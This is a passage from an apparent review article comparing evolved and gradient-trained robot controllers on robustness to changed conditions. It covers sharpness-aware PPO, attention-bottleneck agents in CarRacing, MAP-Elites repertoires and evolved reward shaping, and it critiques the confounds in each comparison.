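$$\text{A: } \tfrac12 \times 99 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.50 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \tfrac12 \times 60 \times 0.1^2 = 0.30$$

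ES guards against the average random change to the weights, whereas a particular fault changes them in one particular direction.

### A version of PPO that seeks flat regions

Gradient-based training can also aim for flat regions. Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique from supervised learning. SAM improves the worst score within a small distance of the current weights, rather than the average score. Each update works like this:

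1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the expected reward fastest.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

In the example with two weights, SAM would prefer controller B, because its steepest direction is less steep than A's.

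Lee and Yoon also tried to prove that flatness leads to robustness. Their argument starts from a controller that draws its actions from a bell curve around an average action. A small weight change $\epsilon$ shifts that average by about $J\epsilon$, where the matrix $J$ (no longer the blurred fitness) describes how the action depends on the weights. If the total reward stays the same for every weight change up to size $\mathcal{E}$, it must also stay the same for the action changes that these weight changes produce. From this they conclude that the controller tolerates action changes up to a size $\Delta$, where

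$$\Delta \le \lVert J \rVert\,\mathcal{E} + O(\mathcal{E}^2)$$

This is weaker than a guarantee because it sets an upper limit on the size of the tolerated changes, not a lower one. The proof also covers only action changes that a single change of weights can produce. In a controller with one weight and one sensor, $a = \theta s$, increasing $\theta$ raises the action when the sensor reads 1 and lowers it when the sensor reads −1, so no change in $\theta$ can reproduce a fault that raises the action in both cases. When the sensor reads 0, changing $\theta$ has no effect on the action.

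*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result with the added assumption that $J$ has full row rank. This means that, in any given state, every small change in the action can be produced by some small change in the weights. The assumption rules out the problem at a reading of 0, but different states may still need different weight changes, and the controller has only one set of weights for the whole trial.

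For changes in physics, Lee and Yoon offer only what they call an informal link, so the case there rests on their experiments. They trained controllers for three simulated robots without any changes to the simulator, five times for each method, and then tested them under altered conditions. These are the average rewards before and after each change:

| Change | Robot | PPO | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
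| Random noise in the actions | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Torso 20% heavier | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
| | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Friction 12% lower | HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
| | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
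| | Walker2d | 4,996 → 4,756 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

PPO with SAM scored higher after every change. It also scored higher before the changes, especially on HalfCheetah, so some of its advantage comes from being better at the task. That can't explain the result for Walker2d with a heavier torso, where the two methods started within 5 per cent of each other and ended 4,500 points apart.

The benefit was not greatest where the theory would suggest. Action noise is the closest of the three changes to what the proof covers, yet both methods lost a lot of reward under it. The heavier torso has no obvious equivalent in the weights, but PPO with SAM lost no reward from it on two of the robots. Friction was harder to handle in a further test on Hopper. When Lee and Yoon raised it by 24 per cent, PPO's reward fell from 3,169 to 581. With SAM it fell from 3,588 to 1,571, a loss of more than half.

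A simple navigation task suggests how SAM might help. Plain PPO took the shortest route through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while PPO with SAM kept farther from them. Keeping that distance helps against many kinds of error, including some that don't resemble a change in the weights.

Lee and Yoon also confirmed that SAM made the landscape flatter. They measured the curvature of the reward in its steepest direction:

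| Robot | PPO | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 15,193 | 276 |
| Hopper | 131 | 81 |
| Walker2d | 7,240 | 272 |

But the size of this reduction doesn't match the gain in robustness very well. Curvature fell by only 38 per cent on Hopper, yet the loss from a heavier torso disappeared, while on HalfCheetah curvature fell by 98 per cent and a third of that loss remained. Three robots provide thin evidence either way, but it's possible that SAM improved the controllers by some means other than flatness.

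Adversarial training, like flatness, can provide this kind of robustness. Lee and Yoon also tested robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a second network learns to disturb the robot during training. RARL lost only 58 points on Hopper and 50 on Walker2d when the torso became heavier. It was more vulnerable to lower friction than PPO with SAM on both robots, and took about four times as long to train on Hopper.

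SAM itself adds comparatively little training time. It computes two gradients per update instead of one, but on Hopper it took only 8 per cent longer than PPO to reach a reward of 3,000. The distance $\rho$ has to suit the task, as the noise level does in ES. On Hopper, 0.01 worked best, smaller values helped little, and 0.05 made training unstable.

Lee and Yoon also combined SAM with TRPO and saw similar benefits under action noise. Their figures for plain TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to those for plain PPO, which looks like a copying error, so the TRPO comparison can't be used to confirm the PPO result under those changes. All the tests were in simulation. They support the idea that seeking flat regions can help with changed physics, but none included ES, so they don't show that ES gains as much from its own kind of flatness.

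### Other ways to measure and seek flatness

SAM in its basic form has the same problem as fixed noise, because it treats a step of a given length as equally important in every direction. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, instead measure a step by how much it changes the controller's action probabilities in the states it visits. For a small step $\epsilon$, this is approximately

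$$\tfrac12\,\epsilon^{T} F \epsilon$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive those probabilities are to each weight. If a weight is connected to a sensor that always reads zero, changing it has no effect on the actions and counts as no distance at all. The two versions of the ReLU neuron, with weights of 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, also become equally robust, since only the behaviour counts.

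Like SAM, SHAPO searches for the worst controller within a small distance and uses the gradient there, but it measures that distance by behaviour. In simulated control tasks, it improved performance and safety during training, and measuring distance by behaviour worked better than measuring it by the weights. Mani and colleagues were trying to prevent accidents while a robot is still learning, which is a different problem from transfer, but the better measure of distance should also be useful in transfer experiments.

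SAM can also improve a learned simulator rather than the controller. *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning by Converging to Flatter Minima* (Ramasubramanian, Freed and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a network that predicts what will happen next, but not to the parts that choose actions. The resulting controllers performed better. Flatness probably helps here by making the predictions more accurate, since their errors can accumulate over a long imagined trial.

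Gradient-based methods may favour flat regions somewhat even without SAM. Many of them use entropy regularization, which gives a controller extra reward for keeping its actions random. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier findings that this smooths the landscape, reduces the number of local optima and leads to flatter solutions. Taking random actions during training could have a similar effect. That might be why TRPO's humanoid walkers tolerated altered weights better than the GA's, although Lehman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

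## Direct comparisons in altered environments

A controller that tolerates changes to its weights may still fail when its environment changes. A direct comparison requires testing evolved and gradient-trained controllers under changed conditions without further training. Only a few studies come close to this, and most of them varied the network or the amount of training along with the training method.

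### A racing game with altered visuals

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, compared agents on two video games. In CarRacing, the agent sees a car from above and steers it around a randomly generated track. It earns up to 1,000 points for covering the track and loses 0.1 points per step. In DoomTakeCover, the agent moves left and right to dodge fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives, up to 2,100.

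Their own agent receives the whole picture but acts on very little of it:

1. Shrink the picture to 96 by 96 pixels and cut it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels.
2. Let every patch divide one vote among all the patches.
3. Add up the votes and keep the ten patches with the most.
4. Pass the positions of these ten patches to a small network with memory, which chooses the action.

The vote uses self-attention, a technique best known from language models. Let $X$ be a table with one row per patch, which contains the patch's 147 colour values. Two learned matrices, $W_k$ and $W_q$, each reduce a row to four numbers, and the votes are

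$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{T}}{\sqrt{147}}\right)$$

The softmax turns each row into positive fractions that sum to 1, so row $i$ shows how patch $i$'s weight is divided among the patches. The sum of column $j$ is the total weight patch $j$ receives.

The controller does not receive the contents of the winning patches, so a new background colour can affect the driving only by changing which patches win. The agent has 3,667 weights, few enough for CMA-ES, the evolution strategy Tang and colleagues used. In CarRacing, they tested 256 candidates per generation, with 16 trials each. The agent reached 900 points, the score that counts as solving the game, within 1,000 generations.

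They compared it with three agents from earlier projects, using released code and, where available, pretrained networks. The training budgets were therefore not matched:

- **PPO agent.** An ordinary image-processing network with about 446,000 weights, trained by PPO.
- **GA agent.** A network with about 4.7 million weights, all evolved by a genetic algorithm.
- **World model.** The same network design as the GA agent. Gradient descent trained its perception to reconstruct pictures of the game, and evolution trained only the small controller.

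Tang and colleagues then shifted the colours of the road and grass, put black bars at the sides of the picture, or added a red blob to the background. These are the average scores over 100 trials:

| Agent | Original | Colours | Bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention agent, evolved | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| GA agent | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO agent | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

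The attention agent never lost more than about 5 per cent of its score, while each of the others lost over 40 per cent under at least one change. In DoomTakeCover, however, it lost 17 per cent with higher walls, and less with a new floor texture or with text hovering at the top of the screen. The world model lost about three-quarters of its score under each change. The altered Doom tests included neither a PPO agent nor the GA agent.

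### Evolution or the bottleneck

The GA agent, which was also evolved, lost about as much as the PPO agent when CarRacing was altered, so evolution does not seem to explain the attention agent's robustness. Averaged over the three changes, the GA agent's score fell from 859 to 650 and the PPO agent's from 865 to 658. The study tested only one trained agent of each kind, and scores varied widely between trials, so even the larger differences between these two agents under a particular change are uncertain.

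The world model and the GA agent have the same network design. The GA agent did much better with the bars and the blob, and worse with the new colours. But the two differed in training goal as well as training method. The world model's perception was trained to reproduce the picture, including details that don't matter for driving, whereas the GA agent's perception was evolved to earn points. PPO also trained its network to earn points, and its score fell about as much as the GA agent's, so the goal probably matters more here than the use of gradients.

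The bottleneck is therefore the most likely explanation. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) also says that the agent generalizes well because it has to decide from a fraction of what it sees.

Evolution did help by making this bottleneck easy to train. Backpropagation gets no useful signal from the choice of patches. A small change in $W_k$ usually leaves the same ten patches selected, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally it replaces one patch with another, and the output jumps. CMA-ES isn't affected by this because it compares only final scores.

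PPO could still train a similar agent by treating the choice of patches as a random action and making choices that earned more reward more likely. *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a related idea on CarRacing with gradient-trained agents that see only small parts of the picture. They scored close to the 660 that a PPO agent with memory averaged in testing when it saw the whole picture. An ordinary PPO agent averaged 824. A PPO agent that received random parts of the picture still averaged 590, so learning where to look seems to have helped only modestly.

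These agents received the contents of the selected areas, each up to 40 pixels wide, rather than only their positions, so colour could still directly influence their driving. The published scores show that gradients can train an agent with a restricted view, but they are for the ordinary game and don't show whether such an agent would match the evolved one when the visuals change.

Gradient-trained agents can also become less sensitive to colour without a bottleneck. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained PPO agents on CarRacing with part of the background in any possible colour. Neither plain randomization nor EPOpt, which concentrates on the worst trials, produced a working driver. Adding a penalty for responding differently to recoloured versions of a scene improved generalization, and the stronger of two penalties worked better. The scores can't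 be compared with those from Tang and colleagues' test because the range of colours was different.

*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) changed an evolved agent's perception by replacing the square patches with segments of similar colour. With ten segments and some further adjustments, the new agent averaged 1,193 points in DoomTakeCover after 700 generations, significantly more than the patch-based agent.

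The bottleneck also has limits. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes suited attention-based agents because the changes left the relevant objects untouched. When they added a second road beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they used an online cat video as the background, the agent stopped and attended to a cat. When they replaced the background with random noise, the agent placed all ten patches on the noise, and its score fell to −58.

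Agents trained from scratch with the noise did better, but they still attended only to the noise. Their average score rose from 452 points with five patches to 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. Using few patches had protected the agent from a few distractions, but it was a disadvantage when distractions were everywhere.

### A six-legged robot in a simulator without luck

Changes in physics are closer to what a robot meets when it leaves the simulator. In experiments by Nisioti and colleagues, OpenAI's ES usually scored best immediately after a change, although many of the tasks were repeats. An initial advantage does not guarantee that a method can learn the new task with further training. After the actions were reversed in two control tasks, nearly all of ES's perturbed copies scored the same, so the scores gave it no direction in which to improve.

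Brych and Cully (2020), in *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks*, controlled more of the differences between the two families, but did not change the conditions. They trained a simulated robot with six legs and 18 joints to walk as far as possible in five seconds. MAP-Elites is an evolutionary algorithm that builds a behaviour repertoire, a stored collection of different controllers for the same robot:

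1. Pick a controller from the collection at random and mutate its weights.
2. Run it once, and record how far the robot walks and what share of the time each leg touches the ground.
3. Sort the six shares into four levels each, which gives $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible types of gait.
4. Store the controller if the collection has none of that type, or if it walks farther than the one already stored.

Both methods used the same simulator and could choose from the same small network designs, with 64 to 282 weights. PPO had a critic as well. Brych and Cully spent somewhat more computing on tuning and testing PPO, about 620 billion simulation steps against 500 billion. They then ran the best settings 20 times for each method and compared the typical PPO controller with the best one in a typical collection:

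| Controller receives | Training steps per run | MAP-Elites | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the time | 255 million | 3.0 m | 1.5 m |
| The angles of the joints | 1.6 billion | 6.9 m | 6.6 m |

Both differences were statistically significant. The first difference probably does not reflect a general weakness of PPO, because the task gave its critic too little information. The time input restarted every second, so the critic could not distinguish the first second of a trial from the last, or a robot on its feet from one on its back. With joint angles as inputs, the difference almost disappeared.

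The simulator was also deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same movement. This suits MAP-Elites, which evaluates each controller only once. With random variation, it would often store gaits that did well by chance instead of better ones, and their recorded distances would be too high. Brych and Cully mention that randomness causes trouble for MAP-Elites and leave noisy observations to later work.

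A deterministic test also leaves out most of what makes transfer hard. A controller whose only input is the time repeats the same commands even after a foot slips and the robot turns. In the simulator, the robot slips the same way every time, so evolution can produce a gait that relies on those slips. The result therefore shows that MAP-Elites can find fast gaits in a particular simulator, but not how far those gaits, or PPO's, would carry the robot on a different floor.

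### Robot swarms

Several of the earlier swarm experiments lacked a gradient-trained controller. van Diggelen, Karagüzel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Heterogeneous Swarm Control Through Hebbian Learning*, included two gradient-based methods, but only in simulation. Their own method evolves rules for changing the network during a trial instead of evolving the weights themselves. Every robot starts with random weights. After each action, the weight between two neurons with activities $n_i$ and $n_j$ changes by

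$$\delta w_{ij} = 0.1\,\left(A_{ij}\,n_i n_j + B_{ij}\,n_i + C_{ij}\,n_j + D_{ij}\right)$$

CMA-ES evolves the numbers $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, which are the same for every robot. The robots' networks become different because their experiences differ. By Kirk and colleagues' definition, this still counts as zero-shot transfer if nothing carries over to the next trial.

In the first task, three simulated walkers carried a beam over hills. In the second, five agents gathered food and avoided poison. MADDPG and MATD3, the gradient-based methods, train a separate controller for each agent with the help of critics that see what all the agents do. Every method had 5.4 million simulation steps, and the researchers repeated each experiment 30 times. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

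| Method | Carrying a beam | Gathering food |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved learning rules | −39 | −1 |
| MADDPG | −231 | −24 |
| MATD3 | −295 | −22 |
| Evolved fixed weights | −276 | −125 |

The evolved learning rules did best in both tasks, but the ordinary evolved networks did worse than both gradient-based methods at gathering food and no better than MADDPG at carrying the beam. The advantage seems to come from changing the weights during the trial. Changing the weights also gives the robots a kind of memory, which had helped gradient-trained controllers on real robots too. The gradient-based methods used default settings, and their controllers had no comparable learning rules. All the tests were in the training environments, so they measured learning rather than transfer.

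Van Diggelen and colleagues evolved controllers for 20 small wheeled robots that had to find the brightest point in an arena 30 metres across. Each robot could measure the light only where it stood, so it could not work out which way to go without the others. The researchers then tested ten real robots in an 8-metre arena and simulated the same arena for comparison. The evolved learning rules scored 0.7 per cent lower on the real robots than in simulation, while two methods with fixed evolved networks each scored more than 10 per cent lower.

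This result is encouraging for controllers that adjust during a trial, but each method tested on real robots had only three runs. Neither gradient-based method was tested on the robots, so the result can't show whether evolved or gradient-trained controllers transfer better from simulation.

Díez and Aznar (2026), in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, explain why they did not compare their controller with ones trained by the gradient-based methods PPO and TRPO. Their simulated robots explore corridors with one camera each and don't communicate. A network compresses each picture into 32 numbers, and the controller acts on those. They argue that PPO and TRPO would learn badly under these restrictions, making the comparison unfair, and call this a "paradigm mismatch".

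The concern is reasonable if the gradient-based methods depend on information that the robots don't have. But a designer working with these robots needs to know which method works best under the same restrictions, so it would be useful to learn that PPO failed even after proper tuning. The evolved swarm was also a hybrid, because before evolution started, its controllers had already been trained with gradients on labelled examples to avoid fixed obstacles.

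Díez and Aznar tested the finished controllers under somewhat altered conditions. The four robots started in one of six formations, rather than the single formation used in training, and the trials were longer. Controllers evolved with CMA-ES visited an average of 19.4 of the 22 areas in the corridors, and those evolved with the cross-entropy method, a simpler evolution strategy, visited 20.4.

Gradient-trained controllers have worked on physical robot swarms in other projects. Díez and Aznar describe a 2021 study that used PPO to train controllers for a group of drones in simulation and then transferred them to real drones. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), which trains controllers to imitate people and previously trained controllers, also includes experiments with real robots. However, each project used its own robots and tasks.

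Comparing the families in simulation would not be enough to rank them for real swarms. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023) points out that the reality gap affects some design methods more than others, so researchers need to test each method on robots.

### Evolved rewards for gradient-trained controllers

Evolution and gradients can also divide the work. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used CMA-ES to adjust the reward and PPO to train the controller. The adjusted reward is

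$$\hat r_\nu(s,a) = r(s,a) + \nu \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the original reward, $\phi$ lists the robot's sensor readings $s$ and actions $a$ on a common scale, and $\nu$ contains one weight for each of them.

Suppose a lunging gait earns 10 points in the training simulator and a calmer one earns 9, but the lunging gait falls when the body is heavier. Over a trial, the readings from a forward-tilt sensor total 2 for the lunging gait and 0.5 for the calmer one. If these totals are added to the scores with a weight of −1, the scores become 8 and 8.5. PPO then learns the calmer gait, even though it still trains with the normal body.

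The method searches for such weights in a loop:

1. Train a controller with PPO in the standard simulator, using the original reward.
2. Let CMA-ES propose 60 versions of $\nu$.
3. Continue PPO training separately for each version, still in the standard simulator.
4. Score the 60 controllers by the original reward in 25 altered simulators.
5. Update CMA-ES with these scores, and start the next round from the best controller.

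PPO never trains on experience from the 25 altered simulators, and CMA-ES receives only each controller's average score. This arrangement could be useful if the owner of a test system will report scores but not what happened during a trial.

Usaratniwart and colleagues varied two properties at once, from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. For a pendulum these were mass and gravity, and for three walking or running robots they were the mass of the torso and the friction of the floor. They tested the controllers in 100 new simulators drawn from the same ranges. The average scores over five training runs were:

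| Task | PPO, standard simulator | PPO, domain randomization | PPO, evolved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

The evolved reward gave better averages than plain PPO on every task. It did better on two tasks and worse on two than domain randomization, which trained on the standard simulator and all 25 altered ones.

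None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with so few runs the test could hardly have produced a significant result. With five runs per method, the lowest possible p-value of the two-sided rank test is $2/252 \approx 0.0079$, which occurs when every run of one method beats every run of the other. The comparisons with plain PPO on the pendulum and Hopper reached this minimum, but the corrected threshold was 0.00625.

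It is less clear that the evolved reward caused the improvement. The full search could use about 490 million training steps (100 rounds of 60 runs, each with 81,920 steps), while plain PPO had 30 million. The search also kept the best of 60 controllers in every round, which could improve the results even if the reward stayed the same. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the experiment with a fixed reward.

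They also tested the controllers beyond the range of the altered simulators, at up to 4.5 times the normal values. The controllers with evolved rewards still scored highly on most tasks when only one of the two properties was outside the range, but performance dropped sharply when both were. Changing only one property at a time would have made the method look considerably more robust.

This may happen because a motor already working near its limit to carry a heavier torso has less force left to handle an unusual floor. But some of the combinations may be too hard for any controller, and nobody trained one specifically for them to test this.

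### What else differed between the methods

Each of these comparisons mixes the training method with something else:

| Study | Change tested | Better arm | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Colours, bars and objects in a video game | Evolved attention agent; the GA and PPO agents lost about the same | Only the attention agent had the bottleneck |
| Nisioti and colleagues | Sensors, physics or actions | ES in most settings | Many tasks were repeats |
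| Brych and Cully | None | MAP-Elites | No luck in the simulator, which suits selection by single trials |
| van Diggelen and colleagues | None in simulation; real robots and a smaller arena for the evolved controllers | Evolved learning rules | Only these controllers changed their weights during a trial, and no gradient-trained controller went onto the robots |
| Usaratniwart and colleagues | Mass, friction or gravity | Evolved reward over plain PPO; mixed against domain randomization | More training and selection from many controllers |

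### How to design a fair test

A fair test would combine each training method with each network design. Take the racing game, and suppose that four groups of agents got these invented scores on altered tracks:

| | Ordinary network | Attention bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with ES | 600 | 880 |
| Trained with PPO | 620 | 870 |

The average effect of the bottleneck is

$$\frac{(880 - 600) + (870 - 620)}{2} = 265$$

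while the average advantage of ES over PPO is

$$\frac{(600 - 620) + (880 - 870)}{2} = -5$$

Researchers who compared only the evolved attention agent with the ordinary PPO agent would find a difference of 260 points and might credit all of it to evolution.

The same algorithm must be able to train both networks. CMA-ES would not be practical for the ordinary PPO network, because it tracks how pairs of weights vary together, and 446,000 weights form about 100 billion pairs. OpenAI's ES can handle networks of that size. Researchers should test a genetic algorithm separately. Backpropagation could also train the attention agent if its vote gradually reduced the influence of weak patches instead of selecting exactly ten.

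Every method should get the same number of simulation steps and the same tuning effort, and researchers should report results at several points during training. In Brych and Cully's second experiment, typical PPO settings were ahead after 75 million steps and typical MAP-Elites settings were ahead after 533 million, so the stopping point could determine which method looked better. Each method may also need its own training reward, as Milano and Nolfi found, but the final test must use the same score for every method.

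Researchers should also choose the final controller in the same way for each method. If they pick the best of 1,000 evolved candidates by testing them in varied simulators, they should pick the best of 1,000 saved PPO controllers in the same way. The simulators used for this choice can't be part of the final test.

Researchers comparing evolved and gradient-trained controllers should choose the changes to the environment before training. Some changes should affect the task itself, such as a new road layout, and others only the appearance, such as a new background. They should test small and large changes, separately and in combination, under the same random conditions for every controller. Training a separate controller under each changed condition would show what score is achievable there.

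Repeating the training matters more than running one controller many times. Suppose training runs differ by a standard deviation of 100 points and individual trials by 300. With one trained controller and 100 trials, the standard error of a method's average is

$$\sqrt{100^2 + \frac{300^2}{100}} \approx 104$$

With ten trained controllers and ten trials each, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{10} + \frac{300^2}{100}} \approx 44$$

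The number of test trials is the same, but the result is more than twice as precise. The extra training takes a lot of computation, which may be why many comparisons include only a few runs.

Finally, researchers should test the same controllers on the same physical robots, including controllers from each method that scored about equally well in simulation. They should alternate between methods, as the OpenAI team did with its robot hand, so that worn motors and draining batteries affect each method equally.

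## Adapting after deployment

A robot that loses a leg may need a gait its original controller never produces. It can try controllers stored in advance, run a network that adjusts itself as the robot moves, or search or train again under the new conditions. Both evolution and gradient training can prepare a robot for any of these options, though few studies compare the two methods directly.

### A map of 13,000 gaits

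MAP-Elites, the evolutionary algorithm that Brych and Cully compared with PPO, keeps the best controller it finds for each type of behaviour. Most evolutionary algorithms would discard a gait that hops slowly on one side, but MAP-Elites keeps it as long as no gait of the same type is faster. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents the algorithm mainly as a way to show designers what is possible, but also mentions that the stored solutions can help when the original behaviour stops working.

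In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used it for this purpose on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Each gait had 36 parameters, which set the size and timing of every joint's swing. They described a gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five levels per leg. This gave a grid of $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells, each with room for one gait.

MAP-Elites tried 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and filled about 13,000 cells. The search took two weeks on one 16-core computer, but a designer has to do it only once per type of robot.

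Mutating the stored gaits worked much better than drawing gaits at random. After 20 million attempts, random drawing had filled about 8,600 cells with gaits averaging 0.06 metres per second, while MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 with gaits averaging 0.22. Good gaits of different types tend to have similar parameters, so a mutated copy of one good gait is often a good gait of another type. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) uses this similarity to reduce the number of trials MAP-Elites needs.

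### Eight trials to walk again

When the robot notices that it has slowed down, a second algorithm searches the grid. Cully and colleagues call the whole method Intelligent Trial and Error:

1. Use each gait's simulated speed as a first prediction of its real speed.
2. Run the most promising gait on the damaged robot for five seconds and measure its speed.
3. Correct the prediction for that gait, and correct the predictions for similar gaits by a smaller amount.
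4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a tested gait reaches 90 per cent of the best speed predicted for any gait.

The corrections come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also keeps track of how uncertain each prediction is. If the robot has tried one gait, $\chi$, and measured a speed of $v$, then the new prediction for another gait $x$ is, ignoring measurement noise,

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,\chi)\,\left(v - P(\chi)\right)$$

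Here $P$ is the simulated speed, and $k$ falls from 1 for identical behaviour towards 0 for very different behaviour. Suppose the simulation predicts 0.40 metres per second for gait A, but the robot manages only 0.10 because the gait relied on the missing leg. Gait B uses the legs in nearly the same way ($k = 0.8$), so its predicted speed drops from 0.38 to 0.14. Gait C uses them very differently ($k = 0.05$), so its prediction only drops from 0.32 to about 0.31. This one failed trial lowers the predictions for all gaits similar to A, so the robot tries C next.

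Cully and colleagues built eight grids and ran the search five times with each one in every condition. These are the median speeds on the real robot, in metres per second, compared with a standard hand-designed gait:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
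| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the search typically took 8 trials and 66 seconds. Unlike Bongard, Zykov and Lipson's robot, this one did not need to identify the damage.

The search can only succeed if the grid contains a suitable behaviour. Cully and colleagues also had a robot arm try to drop a ball into a bin under each of 14 kinds of damage. The arm reached the bin in every run for 12 kinds, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two, because the movements it needed were not in the grid.

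*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor, Reset-free Trial and Error, which also uses MAP-Elites to fill its grid. Like its predecessor, it assumes that some gaits will still work after the robot is damaged, which is more plausible for a robot with six legs than for one with two wheels.

### Which part of the method helps

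The hand-designed gait was an easy opponent, because it could not change. Cully and colleagues therefore removed or replaced parts of their own method and compared the versions on a simulated robot with a missing leg. These are the median speeds, in metres per second:

| How the robot searched | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Gaits picked at random from the grid | 0.21 | 0.26 |
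| Grid and Gaussian process, without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Grid and policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Gaussian process, no grid | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient, no grid | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even picking gaits at random from the grid worked far better than any method without a grid, so most of the benefit came from having many good, varied gaits ready.

The policy gradient's poor results are weak evidence about PPO. The version tested started from a random point and adjusted the 36 gait parameters directly. It needed 15 trials to estimate each gradient, so it could take only one step in 17 trials. PPO could in principle fill the grid in advance, since the later search needs only a description and a predicted speed for each gait.

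### Evolved repertoires and gradient-trained skills

Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, compared evolved repertoires with collections of behaviours that came from gradient-based training. In the gradient-based methods, one network receives an extra input $z$, the number of the skill it should perform. To make the skills differ, a method called DIAYN trains a second network to guess $z$ from the robot's state $s$, and pays the controller a bonus when the guess is good:

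$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the second network gives to the correct skill and $p$ is the chance of picking it blindly. With five skills, $p$ is 0.2. If the second network is 90 per cent sure of the right answer, the bonus is about 1.5, and if it can't tell the skills apart, the bonus is 0. A related method, DADS, pays for skills whose effects on the robot's state are distinctive and predictable. Chalumeau and colleagues tested each of them in two versions. One added the bonus to the ordinary reward, and the other paid it only in trials that were already close to the best known score.

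The study also tested four evolutionary methods. MAP-Elites used a description of behaviour chosen by the researchers, while AURORA learned its own. The other two, PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA, are hybrids that train a critic on the experience of all the controllers and use its gradients to improve some of the copies instead of mutating them at random.

Every method trained for two hours on the same type of graphics processor, five times per task. These are the median best scores on three simulated robots before anything changed:

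| Robot | Best of the four gradient-based methods | PGA-MAP-Elites | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1,710 | 1,450 | 425 |
| Walker (two legs) | 1,190 | 1,220 | 687 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 2,130 | 1,750 | 1,230 |

Chalumeau and colleagues then varied either gravity or the strength of the motors in one leg, testing 20 levels of each. They ran every stored skill 100 times at each level and reported the best one. When the change was less than 50 per cent, the hybrids did about as well as the gradient-based methods, and both did better than plain MAP-Elites and AURORA. Larger changes favoured the evolutionary methods, including the hybrids, and one of these was best in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases. With gravity at a quarter of its normal strength, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40 per cent of its score, while the gradient-based methods lost at least 60 per cent.

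In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach new targets in a maze. The two hybrids did about as well as the gradient-based methods that added the bonus to the reward.

These results support keeping many solutions more than they support evolution. The strongest methods under large changes were generally the hybrids, which use gradients, and plain MAP-Elites started far behind on all three walking tasks. The repertoires also had the advantage of offering more controllers to choose from. A repertoire could hold 1,024, while each gradient-trained network had five skills, because networks of this kind become unstable with many more.

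Prior knowledge may also explain part of the result. MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites were set up to vary how long each foot touches the ground, which is useful when a leg fails. PGA-AURORA, which ran without this guidance, also coped well with extreme changes, but it lost a similar share of its score to the gradient-based methods.

The evolved repertoires were easier to tune. Chalumeau and colleagues tried a range of reasonable settings and found that DADS with the added reward was very sensitive to the choice. Its median result was worse than that of MAP-Elites on every task they checked. However, they measured results by summing the scores in the whole collection, which favours large collections, and they tested only one evolutionary method and one gradient-trained method.

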